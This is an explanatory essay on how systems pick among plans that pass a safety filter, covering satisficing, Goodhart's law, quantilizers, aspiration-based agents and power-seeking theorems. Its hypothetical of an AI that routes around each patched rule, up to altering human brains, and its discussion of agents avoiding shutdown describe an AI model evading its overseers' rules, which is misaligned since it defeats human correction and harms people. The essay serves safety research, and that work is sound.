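# Choosing among plans that all pass safety filters: the tie-breaker problem

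## What a safety filter leaves undecided

Many automated systems, and many people, decide what to do by discarding the options that break some rule and then picking one of those that remain. The tie-breaker problem concerns the second step, where the rule for picking can favor one quality so strongly that it selects the kind of extreme plan the first step was meant to exclude. Researchers meet the problem in theoretical designs for AI agents, language models that produce many answers and keep one, automatic software repair and self-driving cars. It has roots in the economics of the 1950s.

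A travel agent can face the same problem. Suppose a client has to be in Lisbon by noon on Friday, wants to pay less than $600 and will accept one change of planes. Forty itineraries meet these conditions, and the agent needs some other way to choose one. If the agent always books the cheapest, the client may well get only 35 minutes to change planes in Frankfurt, because few travellers want such a short connection and the airline charges less for it. An agent who chose at random would book a bad connection only as often as bad connections occur among the forty.

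A *plan* is any candidate output that a system would carry out, such as an itinerary, a series of actions, a program, an answer, or a path for a car. A *safety filter* is a pass-or-fail check on each plan before the choice, and the plans that pass make up the *passing set*. The *tie-breaker* is the criterion or procedure used to pick one plan from that set. The plans are tied only in that they all passed the filter, and they may differ enormously in other ways. A *false pass* is a plan that passes the filter although it is harmful or wrong, like the itinerary through Frankfurt.

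The fare is a *proxy score*, a number that a computer can calculate and that stands in for what the client wants, sometimes wrongly. Here, a lower fare counts as better. A *hidden cost* is a harm that neither the filter nor the score measures, such as the client missing the connection and then a wedding. The *base distribution* is where plans come from before any selection. It might be the trips people ordinarily book on this route, or the answers a language model gives when nobody selects among them.

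### Four ways to pick

The laziest procedure takes the *first plan found*: the system generates plans, checks each one and stops when one passes. In a *random draw* the system picks a passing plan by chance, in proportion to its probability under the base distribution or some other stated distribution. An *extreme choice* takes the single passing plan with the highest score, an operation that mathematicians write as arg max. Between the random draw and the extreme choice lies the *soft choice*, a draw in which higher-scoring plans are more likely. The usual formula weights each plan exponentially by its score:

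P(x) = Q(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z

Here Q(x) is the probability of plan x under the base distribution, s(x) is its score, and Z is the sum of the weights in the passing set, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature T sets how strongly the score counts. One extra point of score makes a plan about 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. As T grows, the soft choice approaches a random draw, and as T shrinks towards zero, it approaches an extreme choice.

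Taking the first plan found can be a mild choice or an extreme one, depending on the order of the search. If the system samples plans from the base distribution and stops at the first that passes, each plan has the same chance of being chosen as in a random draw. If the system works down a list from the highest score to the lowest, it makes an extreme choice, because the first plan to pass is the highest-scoring plan that passes.

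Any criterion can be applied in any of these ways. Suppose the criterion is simplicity, and a program's score is minus its length in bits. A system could try programs in random order and keep the first that passes, so simplicity would matter only if the generator already favoured short programs. It could make a soft choice in which each extra bit halves a program's probability, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1.44. Or it could return the shortest passing program. Saying only that a system "prefers simple plans" identifies the criterion but not how strongly the system favours it.

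### "Good enough" does not pick an option

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Herbert Simon, 1955) set out to replace the all-calculating "economic man" of textbook theory with a chooser of limited knowledge and computing power. In Simon's simplest rule, every outcome is satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the chooser looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. This approach, which became known as satisficing, was meant to save computation. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions, where looking sixteen moves ahead allows about 10^24 legal variations. By searching for a good move instead of the best one, he cut the lines of play to fewer than 100.

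Simon also pointed out that a goal can itself become a filter. In linear programming, a feasible program respects given limits, such as the size of the work force, and the optimal program is the best of the feasible ones. If planners ask only that the pay-off exceed some amount, the goal becomes one more limit, leaving no ranking among the programs that meet every limit.

Simon acknowledged that several actions may be satisfactory, or none. When there are several, he proposed treating the first satisfactory one that the chooser examines as the one selected. This works for somebody selling a house, because the offers arrive one after another. It works less well for a chess player who has several ways to force mate, because, as Simon admitted, no theory predicted which one the player would examine first. The order hardly matters in chess, since every forced mate wins, but it matters a good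 deal with a fallible safety filter, because some of the plans that pass are unsafe.

Simon's other remedy was to let the standard change. A chooser who easily finds satisfactory options becomes more demanding, which tends to reduce the number of satisfactory options towards one. If the standard is a proxy score, though, raising it until only one plan passes selects the plan with the highest score, a result Simon was not concerned with.

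Philosophers have also asked what could justify taking a good-enough option when a better one is in view. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, defends satisficing as a rule for ending a search. A hungry person walking down a cafeteria line, for example, takes the first adequate meal and gets on with the day. But when the chooser can already see all the options and their ranking is clear, Schmidtz finds it hard to see the point of choosing a lesser one. Byron, in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, asks how it can be rational to open the Shiraz because it is satisfactory if you prefer the Zinfandel and that preference already takes every relevant reason into account.

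Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, turns this into a dilemma. A house seller may reasonably accept $150,000 even while expecting that a better offer would come with time. But if the same buyer puts $150,000 and $160,000 on the table together and lets the seller pick, taking the smaller sum makes no sense. Yet $150,000 is just as good enough in both cases, so being good enough cannot be what justified the sale. Perhaps the justification was the strain of holding out. In that case a maximizer who counts strain as a cost would give the same advice, and satisficing has no separate work to do. (Tenenbaum goes on to defend satisficing on other grounds, which concern long projects with vague goals, such as running a marathon some day.)

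Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, replies that a reason can justify an option without requiring it. A person offered nine million units of well-being or nine million and one has an excellent reason to take either, and the same reason covers both. Tucker compares this with Buridan's ass, the donkey placed between two equally attractive options, where the case for one is just as much a case for the other. Tucker describes the result as a stalemate, with no good argument yet for or against satisficing. Even if any of several options is permitted, a procedure for taking one is still missing. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* describes how the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser separate choosing, where reasons decide between the options, from picking, where they do not. People pick a can of soup off the shelf without trouble, but somebody has to specify how a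 machine should pick.

The whole debate assumes that the ranking is right. Tucker makes this explicit by limiting the argument to "transparent" situations, in which the agent knows every option and how they all compare. Safety filters matter most where nobody has that knowledge. The seller should prefer $160,000 to $150,000 because the seller wants money. But if the highest offers came disproportionately from buyers who never pay, the seller would have an ordinary reason to pass over the top offer, one that even a committed maximizer could accept.

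### When the original goal breaks the tie

The most natural tie-breaker is the system's original goal. A designer notices an unacceptable plan, adds a rule against it, and lets the system continue pursuing that goal. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that if plan X served the goal best and a rule now excludes it, the best remaining plan is often X', the plan most like X that the rule fails to cover.

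The entry's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. When it turns to cocaine, they penalize every drug on the list of prohibited substances, so it starts planning research into a new, unlisted drug. After further patches, it builds a separate machine to administer the heroin, then pays humans to do it, then plans an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After the last patch it goes back to taking out the garbage, and everything looks fine until it is too capable for anyone to edit. Then it discovers that it can alter human brains to make them produce their own opiates.

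The goal ranks plans by a property that heroin shares with its near neighbours. Each patch removes one plan but doesn't change the ranking, so a system can move on to a neighbouring plan without any malice towards the rules. A pass-or-fail filter is stricter than the penalties in the story, since a system may accept a penalty when the gain is large enough, but the filter still leaves the neighbouring plans available.

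According to Arbital, the pattern requires a system that searches for whatever satisfies the goal, a space of plans too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant neighbours of X, and designers who lack an exact specification of what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition. A person can check all nine squares, so a rule against playing in the centre does exclude the centre. When there are too many plans to check, the entry recommends listing permitted plans rather than forbidden ones.

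One commenter on the page doubts that anyone sensible would build a system to maximize a goal minus some improvised penalties, since the design looks doomed. The disagreement is about whether advanced systems will maximize anything at all over a rich space of plans. A system that filters plans for safety and then picks the highest-scoring one left is still maximizing in this way.

### A thousand plans, ten of them bad

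A tie-breaker can make a system much more likely to choose a false pass, a plan the filter should have rejected. Suppose a filter accepts 1,000 plans, of which 990 are sound and 10 are false passes. Picking a plan uniformly at random selects a false pass 1% of the time. Now suppose the system scores each plan and picks the highest scorer. If the sound plans' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the false passes' scores have the same spread but a mean of 2, the system picks a false pass about two times in three.

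The ten win so often because only the highest score in each group counts. Among the 990 sound plans the best score averages about 3.2. Among the ten false passes it averages about 3.5. The exact probability is

∫ 10 · φ(x − 2) · Φ(x − 2)^9 · Φ(x)^990 dx ≈ 0.67

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a score below x. The integral adds up, over every possible x, the chance that one false pass scores x while the other nine and all 990 sound plans score less. More candidates make matters worse. With 99,000 sound plans and 1,000 false passes, the filter errs at the same rate, yet the top scorer is a false pass about 98% of the time.

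The answer is very different when the score relates to the filter's mistakes in other ways. In each row below, the sound plans' scores still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Scores of the 10 false passes | A uniform draw picks a false pass | The top scorer is a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 1% | 67% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 1% | 42% |
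| Mean −2, standard deviation 1 | 1% | a few times in a million |

The danger of an extreme choice depends on how the score relates to the filter's mistakes at the top end of the scale. If the two are unrelated, the error rate stays at 1% however extreme the choice, and if false passes tend to score lower than good plans, they are almost never chosen. The row with the wider spread is easy to misjudge in practice, because someone who compared the average scores of good and bad plans would find no difference and might call the tie-breaker harmless, although it raises the error rate about fortyfold.

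A soft choice falls in between. With false passes at a mean of 2, a soft choice at temperature 1 picks a false pass about 7% of the time. A designer who tested the system only at that setting would get little warning of the 67% rate.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four mechanisms behind it:

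- *Regressional*: the score is only partly correlated with the goal, so the top scorer tends to disappoint. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players who are less good than their height suggests.
- *Extremal*: strong selection reaches plans unlike the ones on which the correlation held.
- *Causal*: raising the score does nothing for the goal, as when somebody carries an umbrella to make it rain.
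- *Adversarial*: some other agent manipulates the score.

The thousand plans are closest to the extremal kind of failure, since nearly all of them are sound and the bad ones are among the few that score highest. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this kind of failure may not show up under weak optimization. They illustrate a remedy with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but the hardest possible selection might always pick the rotten one. The quantilizer applies this idea by choosing at random from the better-scoring plans.

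To compare procedures it helps to have a measure of how hard each one selects. The standard measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the distribution P of the final choice with the base distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is the average, over the plans the system might choose, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each plan. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Suppose the thousand passing plans came from 100,000 equally likely candidates. A random draw from the passing set makes each passing plan 100 times as likely as it was before, so the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Even a random draw therefore involves some selection. The ten false passes made up one in 10,000 of the candidates and now make up one in 100 of the passing plans, although the filter has also removed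 any harmful plans it recognized.

When false passes have a mean of 2, the soft choice at a temperature of 1 adds about 0.6 nats to this. Taking the top scorer adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for a total of 11.5 nats in every row of the table, whether the system picks a false pass two times in three or almost never.

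## Agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum

A designer can try to avoid extreme choices by giving a system a target to hit instead of a score to maximize. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents of this kind. For instance, a climate-managing system would have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP, rather than maximize some function of temperature and GDP. The project's members call the desired range an *aspiration*. They worked out the approach in a series of online posts, up to *Outlook*, by Heitzig, jossoliver and colleagues (2024).

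Unlike Simon's satisfactory level, an aspiration has an upper limit. A satisficer that needs at least fourteen apples succeeds if it brings home forty-two, so it may go on maximizing. An agent with an aspiration of exactly fourteen fails if it brings home more.

In the basic design, the agent has a world model that gives the probability of each result of each action. Every step changes a measured quantity, such as the number of apples in stock, and the changes add up to a total. The agent must make the *expected* total equal the target or, in a later version, fall inside a target interval.

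### How many plans hit the target

Suppose the agent has to bring home fourteen apples within a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. If harvested apples count as positive and eaten ones as negative, it has thirteen options a day and about 62.7 million possible plans for the week (assuming it starts with some apples to eat). Only one plan yields the maximum of forty-two apples, but 965,644 plans yield fourteen, and about 2.9 million yield between thirteen and fifteen.

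The same contrast holds when the agent may also randomize. Its possible policies then form a continuous space with a large number of dimensions, d. Typically only one or a few policies maximize the expected total. The policies that hit a target value exactly form a surface with d − 1 dimensions, and those that land in an interval fill a region with all d dimensions. Heitzig's team prefers intervals because hitting a value exactly still takes a very precise policy, and they worry that such policies are special in ways that might be dangerous.

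So the aspiration works like a filter with a very large passing set, and the agent still needs a tie-breaker.

### Mixing two actions to hit the average

An agent can meet a target for an expected value in a terrible way. It could find the policy with the highest possible total and the policy with the lowest, then choose between them at random, with the probabilities set so that the expected total equals the target. If its task were to restore the pre-industrial climate, measured by global mean temperature, it might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect so that the expected temperature exactly matched the pre-industrial one.

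The team's algorithm uses milder ingredients. At each step the agent picks one action that falls short of the target and one that overshoots it. It gives each action its own sub-target, the value closest to the overall target that the action can still achieve. If the overall target is E and the two sub-targets are E₋ and E₊, it takes the overshooting action with probability

p = (E − E₋) / (E₊ − E₋)

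An agent at home wants 2.5 apples on average. It can stay in, walk to the market, or take a bus that has a two-in-three chance of arriving before the market closes. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Walking yields 3 to 6 apples, the bus yields 2 to 4 on average, and staying in yields none. If the agent chooses between staying in and walking, its sub-targets are 0 and 3 apples. To average 2.5, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack if it goes.

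If the agent considers the bus instead of walking, 2.5 already lies within the bus's range of 2 to 4, so it takes the bus for certain. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, on arrival the agent aims for 3.75, which is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. To do this, it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. The bus arrives in time two times in three, so the plan's expected value is two thirds of 3.75, or 2.5.

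The team proved that this procedure meets any achievable target in expectation if the world model is correct. Individual outcomes can still miss the target. For example, suppose an agent aims to end up with one apple and can buy zero or one a day for two days. It might toss a coin each day, which would leave it with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples another quarter of the time, even though it could have bought exactly one.

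The proof holds for any pair of actions with one below the target and one above it, so designers can use any criterion to choose the pair. An obvious one is to prefer the least extreme actions.

### Fourteen apples in a week

The team tried this on the fourteen apples with two simple measures of how extreme an action is. Both look reasonable, and the agent minimizes the one being tested again each day.

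One measure compares the target with the range of totals that the agent could still reach after an action. If the target is near the edge of that range, the agent has little room left, so the measure scores actions higher when they keep the target near the middle. After harvesting *a* apples on the first day, the agent can end the week with any total from *a* − 36 to *a* + 36, and the middle of that range is *a*. The agent therefore harvests six apples, the daily maximum, because that brings *a* as close as possible to the target of fourteen. On the second day it needs eight more and again takes six. On the third day it takes the last two, and it does nothing for the rest of the week.

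The other measure is based on the size of the day's harvest, with zero as the least extreme amount. Under this measure, the agent picks nothing for four days because it could still collect all fourteen apples later. On the fifth day it picks two, since the last two days can supply only twelve, and then it picks six on each of those days.

Adding the two measures together does not solve the problem. If *r* apples remain to be collected and the agent takes *a* of them today, it minimizes (*r* − *a*)² + *a*², which is smallest when *a* is half of *r*. Half of fourteen is seven, which is more than the daily limit, so the agent takes six on the first day.

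| What the agent minimizes each day | Apples on days 1 to 7 | Sum of squared harvests |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the target from the middle of the reachable range | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Size of the day's harvest | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 76 |
| Both measures added together | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple by day 7 | 58 |
| (For comparison: a steady harvest) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 28 |

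Harvesting two apples a day would have been enough, but none of the three agents finds that plan. The team attributes this to the fact that the measures cover only one step ahead. Harvesting nothing on Monday is mild, but it helps make it necessary to harvest six on Saturday and Sunday. An agent that minimized the sum of squared harvests over the whole week would take two a day.

Looking further ahead fixes this example, but the team also changed how strongly the agent applies its measures. They recommend that the agent choose at random, favouring actions with a lower loss. To keep enough randomness, a designer can fix the odds between the most and least likely actions. If those odds are ten to one, the chance of taking six apples on the first day under the first measure drops from 100% to about 17%. The agent also eats six apples about 1.7% of the time, which makes the rest of its week harder.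 With thirteen actions and the same odds, no action can have a probability above about 45%, whatever the measure.

Designers who have several measures can also chain them as filters. The agent keeps the actions whose loss on one measure is in the bottom tenth of the range, filters those by another measure, and so on, then makes a soft choice among those left. This prevents an excellent score on one measure from offsetting a terrible score on another, which can happen when the agent adds the scores together. But each filter leaves fewer actions for later filters, and in the last days of an episode only one action may still meet the target.

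The team warns against trusting even the best combination of safety measures. Even a long list may omit something, and the combined measure is then another misspecified objective. An agent that strictly minimizes it will make an extreme choice based on a faulty score, which aspirations were meant to prevent.

### Several targets at once, and a return to scores

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities. A shopper's aspiration might be ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent chooses one action freely, by any criterion, and then picks others that can pull the expected totals back towards the target. It selects among these actions at random, giving the freely chosen one as much probability as the target allows. The guarantee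 still holds, and the computation needed to prepare for a task grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Comparing whole policies one by one would quickly become impossible, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

The paper also proposes safety measures based on what the agent could do later. *Disordering potential* is the entropy of the most unpredictable future that the agent could cause from a given state if it malfunctioned or wanted to cause chaos. A high value means that the agent is in a position to do a lot of damage. However, all the apple picker's actions would score the same on this measure, because it has the same thirteen options on every remaining day whatever it harvests today. Measures of this kind help only if they are based on the right feature of the future. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing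 any of these measures and again propose a soft choice.

Heitzig's more recent work takes a different route and gives the agent an objective again. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without guessing which goals they actually have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised measure from a list of axioms. One person's power is

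I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where C(g) is roughly the probability that the person attains goal g, discounted for delay. Someone who can secure any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has 4 × (1/2)² = 1 inside the logarithm and therefore 0 bits. The measure then combines individuals in a way that gives extra weight to those with little power.

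The agent chooses at random, favoring actions with higher scores. When the outcomes are certain, each additional bit of long-term human power makes an action 2^β times as likely, where β sets how hard the agent optimizes. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham list a finite β as their protection against over-optimization. As with temperature, the effect depends on the setting. At β = 20, an extra bit makes an action about a million times as likely. The target also no longer has an upper end, because more human power always counts as better. The design therefore relies on its measure of human power being right, and on β being small enough to limit the damage where the measure is wrong.

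### What a uniform draw favours

If every criterion is suspect, a designer might choose uniformly at random from the satisfactory options. Dima and colleagues see some merit in this, since "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way." That is true if harmful options are rare, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to think they may be common.

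Their simplest example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. Either a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. Survival stands for power because it keeps more options open. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three endings in six orders. An agent that maximizes value chooses death in two of these orders and survival in the other four.

A satisficer that draws uniformly from the endings worth at least 3 survives as often as the maximizer, two times in three when averaged over the six orders. In two of the orders death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are both worth at least 3, so it survives half the time.

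The general theorem concerns two sets of outcomes, A and B. A can be read as the outcomes available without gaining power, and B as those that require it. A decision rule is *retargetable* from A to B if, for every goal that makes it favour A, there are n ways of swapping the values of outcomes that make it favour B instead, and all the goals produced this way are different. Counting these goals shows that, among all the versions of a goal made by reshuffling its values across outcomes, at least n times as many make the rule favour B as make it favour A. With n = 99, at most 1% of the versions make it favour A.

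B must contain n *copies* of A, meaning that swapping outcome labels turns A into different parts of B. Having more options is not enough. Suppose A is one certain outcome, and B offers two gambles between two other outcomes, one at 70:30 and one at 30:70. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, a maximizer prefers A in four of the six orders, although B has twice as many options.

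Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for maximizers, minimizers, soft choosers, satisficers, agents that take the best of k uniform draws, and quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes. It holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, so optimizing less hard does not remove it.

The theorem is about most goals, though, and a designer usually has one goal in mind. If an agent with a fixed goal picks uniformly at random among satisfactory outcomes, the chance that it seeks power depends only on the share of those outcomes that require it to gain power first. Nobody has calculated that share for a realistic task.

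Whether the agent draws actions or outcomes at random also matters. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is very different from driving to a random destination. Gaining power usually takes many coordinated steps, which random actions rarely produce. A system that draws an outcome and then plans competently will take whatever steps that outcome requires. Aspiration-based agents draw their actions one step at a time, which is closer to turning the wheel at random, although they keep steering back towards the target. The theorem doesn't apply to them if they choose using a measure that is not an expected utility, such as disordering potential, but their safety then depends on that measure.

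### Do the theorems show that agents will seek power?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that theorems of this kind do not support the conclusion people usually want to draw from them. The argument for catastrophic risk requires that many intelligent agents would pursue something like power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control, not just that power would be useful to them. Money is useful for most people's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad mainly targets a 2021 theorem by Turner and other colleagues, which the 2022 paper generalizes, but expects many of the objections to apply to the more general version too.

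Thorstad objects partly to the word "power". In the 2021 model, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve its goals, which might include saving the whales. The theorem shows that such agents tend to keep their options open and avoid being shut down. Showing that they would seize resources from humans requires a further argument, which Thorstad finds largely missing.

Thorstad also objects to reasoning from reshuffled goals. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values describes a robber, but that doesn't show the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of criminal reshufflings without making this person any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, the training that gives an AI system its goals need not make all reshufflings equally likely.

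I think this is a good objection to predicting what trained agents will want from a count of possible goals. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. But the objection does not help a designer who actually draws uniformly from a list of outcomes, because the draw has no equivalent of a good upbringing to make harmful outcomes less likely. If the designer adds a hundred harmful outcomes that pass the filter to the list, the chance of a harmful result goes up.

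Another of Thorstad's objections applies fully to the uniform draw. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either this is an easy solution to shutdown resistance, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

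A uniform draw gives every listed outcome the same probability, even when many of the outcomes are nearly identical. The draw will rarely pick counting sheep if the designer lists it as one outcome, but will pick it almost every time if the designer lists a million ways of doing it, even though the agent's abilities and the dangers around it are the same. "Choose at random" is therefore an incomplete instruction until somebody specifies the distribution and gives a reason to think that harmful plans are rare in it.

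## Quantilizers: drawing at random from the better plans

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed starting with a distribution of plans that people already have some reason to trust, such as those a human might carry out, and drawing at random from the ones that score well. Taylor called a system that does this a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's 2016 workshop paper on the idea, gives the example of an AI system designed to cure cancer. Cancer rates would fall if more people died of something else first, and a maximizer with a carelessly written goal might cause those deaths. Hardly any human working on cancer would try this, so a quantilizer that draws from human-like plans would rarely try it either.

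### How the draw works

A quantilizer needs a base distribution Q, a score, and a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the best ones until together they make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and draws one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. It draws from the top 10% when q = 0.1 and imitates the base distribution when q = 1. As q shrinks towards zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring plan that the base distribution can produce.

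The fraction refers to probability, not the number of plans. If the best plan has a base probability of 6% and the second best has 9%, the top 10% consists of the best plan's 6% and 4 percentage points of the second plan's 9%. The quantilizer therefore picks the best plan 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time.

Several plans may tie at the cut-off score, so a quantilizer needs its own tie-breaker. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) puts tied plans in an arbitrary order. Turner and Tadepalli instead divide the leftover probability among the tied plans in proportion to their base probabilities. Taylor's guarantee holds under both methods.

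### Why the expected harm is limited

A quantilizer never makes a plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. It discards some plans and scales up the rest by 1/q, except that a plan at the cut-off may get less. So if P(x) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan x,

P(x) ≤ Q(x)/q

Now let c(x) be the hidden cost of plan x, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all plans gives

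Σ P(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ Q(x) · c(x)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of drawing from the base distribution. Drawing from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of drawing from the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The score doesn't appear in the inequality, so the limit holds however badly someone wrote it.

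A travel agent could book flights this way. Suppose the fares people ordinarily pay on a route follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100, and the agent scores each booking by how much it saves compared with the average fare. One ordinary booking in 10,000 ends in a disaster that costs the client $20,000, and the others have no hidden cost, so the average hidden cost is $2. The agent doesn't know which bookings will end in disaster, and in the worst case they are all among the cheapest.

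| Share of bookings kept (q) | Average saving on the fare | Expected hidden cost, at worst | Guaranteed net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $2 | −$2 |
| 50% | $80 | $4 | $76 |
| 10% | $175 | $20 | $155 |
| 5% | $206 | $40 | $166 |
| 1% | $267 | $200 | $67 |
| 0.1% | $337 | $2,000 | −$1,663 |

The guarantee is best at a q of about 5%. Below that, the fare improves slowly while the possible harm doubles each time q is halved. If the disasters are unrelated to the fare, the expected hidden cost stays at $2 in every row, but the agent can't know that.

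Demski and Garrabrant say a designer could set q by dividing the average error in the base distribution by the error the designer will accept. With an average hidden cost of $2 and an acceptable expected hidden cost of $40, q would be 5%. Demski and Garrabrant also call the method risky, because lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. A designer who looked only at the fares in the table would therefore keep lowering it.

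*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives further theoretical support for a moderate setting. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy score will cause a catastrophe unless designers have put an astronomical amount of information into the score. With only a modest amount of information, an agent under tight enough limits can still do better than the status quo. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". Its agent is limited by an adjustable optimization pressure and isn't a quantilizer.

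### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among rules with this kind of guarantee. A rule that keeps the expected hidden cost within 10 times the base level, whichever plans carry the cost, can't make any plan more than 10 times as likely as before. If it made one plan 30 times as likely, all the hidden cost might come from that plan, and the expected cost would then be 30 times the base level.

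Every such rule must therefore respect the same cap on each plan's probability. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under those caps by giving the best plan as much probability as its cap allows, then doing the same for the next best, and so on until all the probability is assigned.

Dropping the very highest scorers too and drawing from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile does not improve the theorem's guarantee. This range still contains a tenth of the base distribution, so the worst case is still 10 times the base cost, and the expected score is lower. Trimming the top makes sense only if the designer has some evidence that errors are concentrated there. The theorem assumes the designer knows nothing about the hidden cost except its average in the base distribution.

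Even that average can be hard to estimate. A travel agent who studied 5,000 ordinary bookings would more likely than not see no disasters, and might conclude that the hidden cost was zero. The guaranteed limit on expected cost, calculated as 1/q times that estimate, would then also be zero.

The other assumption, that hidden costs are never negative, excludes hidden benefits. Carey works out what happens when each plan may also have an unmeasured benefit of up to some amount b. If the average net cost in the base distribution is at most k, the quantilizer's expected net cost can be as high as

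k/q + (1 − q) · b/q

The extra term appears because benefits on most plans can offset larger losses on a few in the average. If ordinary bookings may have hidden benefits of up to $10 each, the limit for the top 1% rises from $200 to $1,190, even though the base average is still $2.

### A random draw from a filter

The same arithmetic applies to safety filters. Let s be the pass rate, the fraction of the base distribution that the filter accepts. Drawing at random from the passing set makes each passing plan 1/s times as likely as before, so the expected hidden cost of the draw is at most 1/s times the base level.

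With a pass rate of 1%, the limit is 100 times the base cost, or $200 in the travel example. With a pass rate of one in a billion, the limit is $2 billion, which is useless because even a disastrous booking costs only $20,000. A filter that tests whether a plan completes a very hard task can easily be this selective, since almost no ordinary plan would complete it.

A stricter filter has a weaker guarantee because the bound doesn't account for the harmful plans that the filter removes. If a share m of the base distribution's hidden cost survives the filter, the expected hidden cost of a random draw is exactly m/s times the base level. A filter that accepts 1% of plans and removes 99% of the hidden cost therefore leaves the expected hidden cost unchanged. A draw from the passing set is safer than a draw from the base distribution only if the filter removes harmful plans at a higher rate than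 harmless ones.

A system can also apply a quantilizer to the plans that pass. If 1% of plans pass the filter and the system draws at random from the top 10% of those, the expected harm is at most 1,000 times (100 × 10) that of a draw from the base distribution. Picking the top-scoring plan that passes could be far worse, since it puts all the probability on a single plan.

### Adding base probability to the score

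Designers often seek similar protection by changing the score. They add a multiple of the logarithm of a plan's base probability, which penalizes unusual plans, and then maximize the total. Carey points out that this can still settle on one fixed plan, even though it looks like a compromise between the goal and ordinary behaviour.

Suppose one plan has a score of 12 and a base probability of one in a thousand, while another has a score of 20 and a base probability of one in a million. Adding the natural logarithm of the base probability to each score gives totals of about 5.1 and 6.2. The system therefore picks the rarer plan every time, which raises its probability a millionfold. If that plan is the one with the hidden harm, the penalty for unusualness has done nothing to limit it.

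The problem gets worse when plans vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. Each exact angle then has a base probability of zero, and Carey shows that a rule that always picks one of them can cause arbitrarily large losses. Carey also reports that the published algorithms for combining imitation with reward were all variations on a weighted sum, and that using them to cope with a faulty reward could cause losses just as large.

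A soft choice still draws at random, so it does not settle on one plan. But it has no fixed cap like 1/q on how much it can scale up a plan's probability. The scaling factor grows exponentially with the plan's score, so the cap depends on how high the scores can go.

### When imitation or maximization is safer

Carey also asks which rule has the best guarantee when hidden effects can be good as well as bad. The answer depends on which kinds of effect have a limit.

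| Hidden effects of plans | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits are limited, losses can be any size | A quantilizer |
| Losses are limited, benefits can be any size | Either maximizing the score or imitating the base distribution |
| Both can be any size | Imitating the base distribution |

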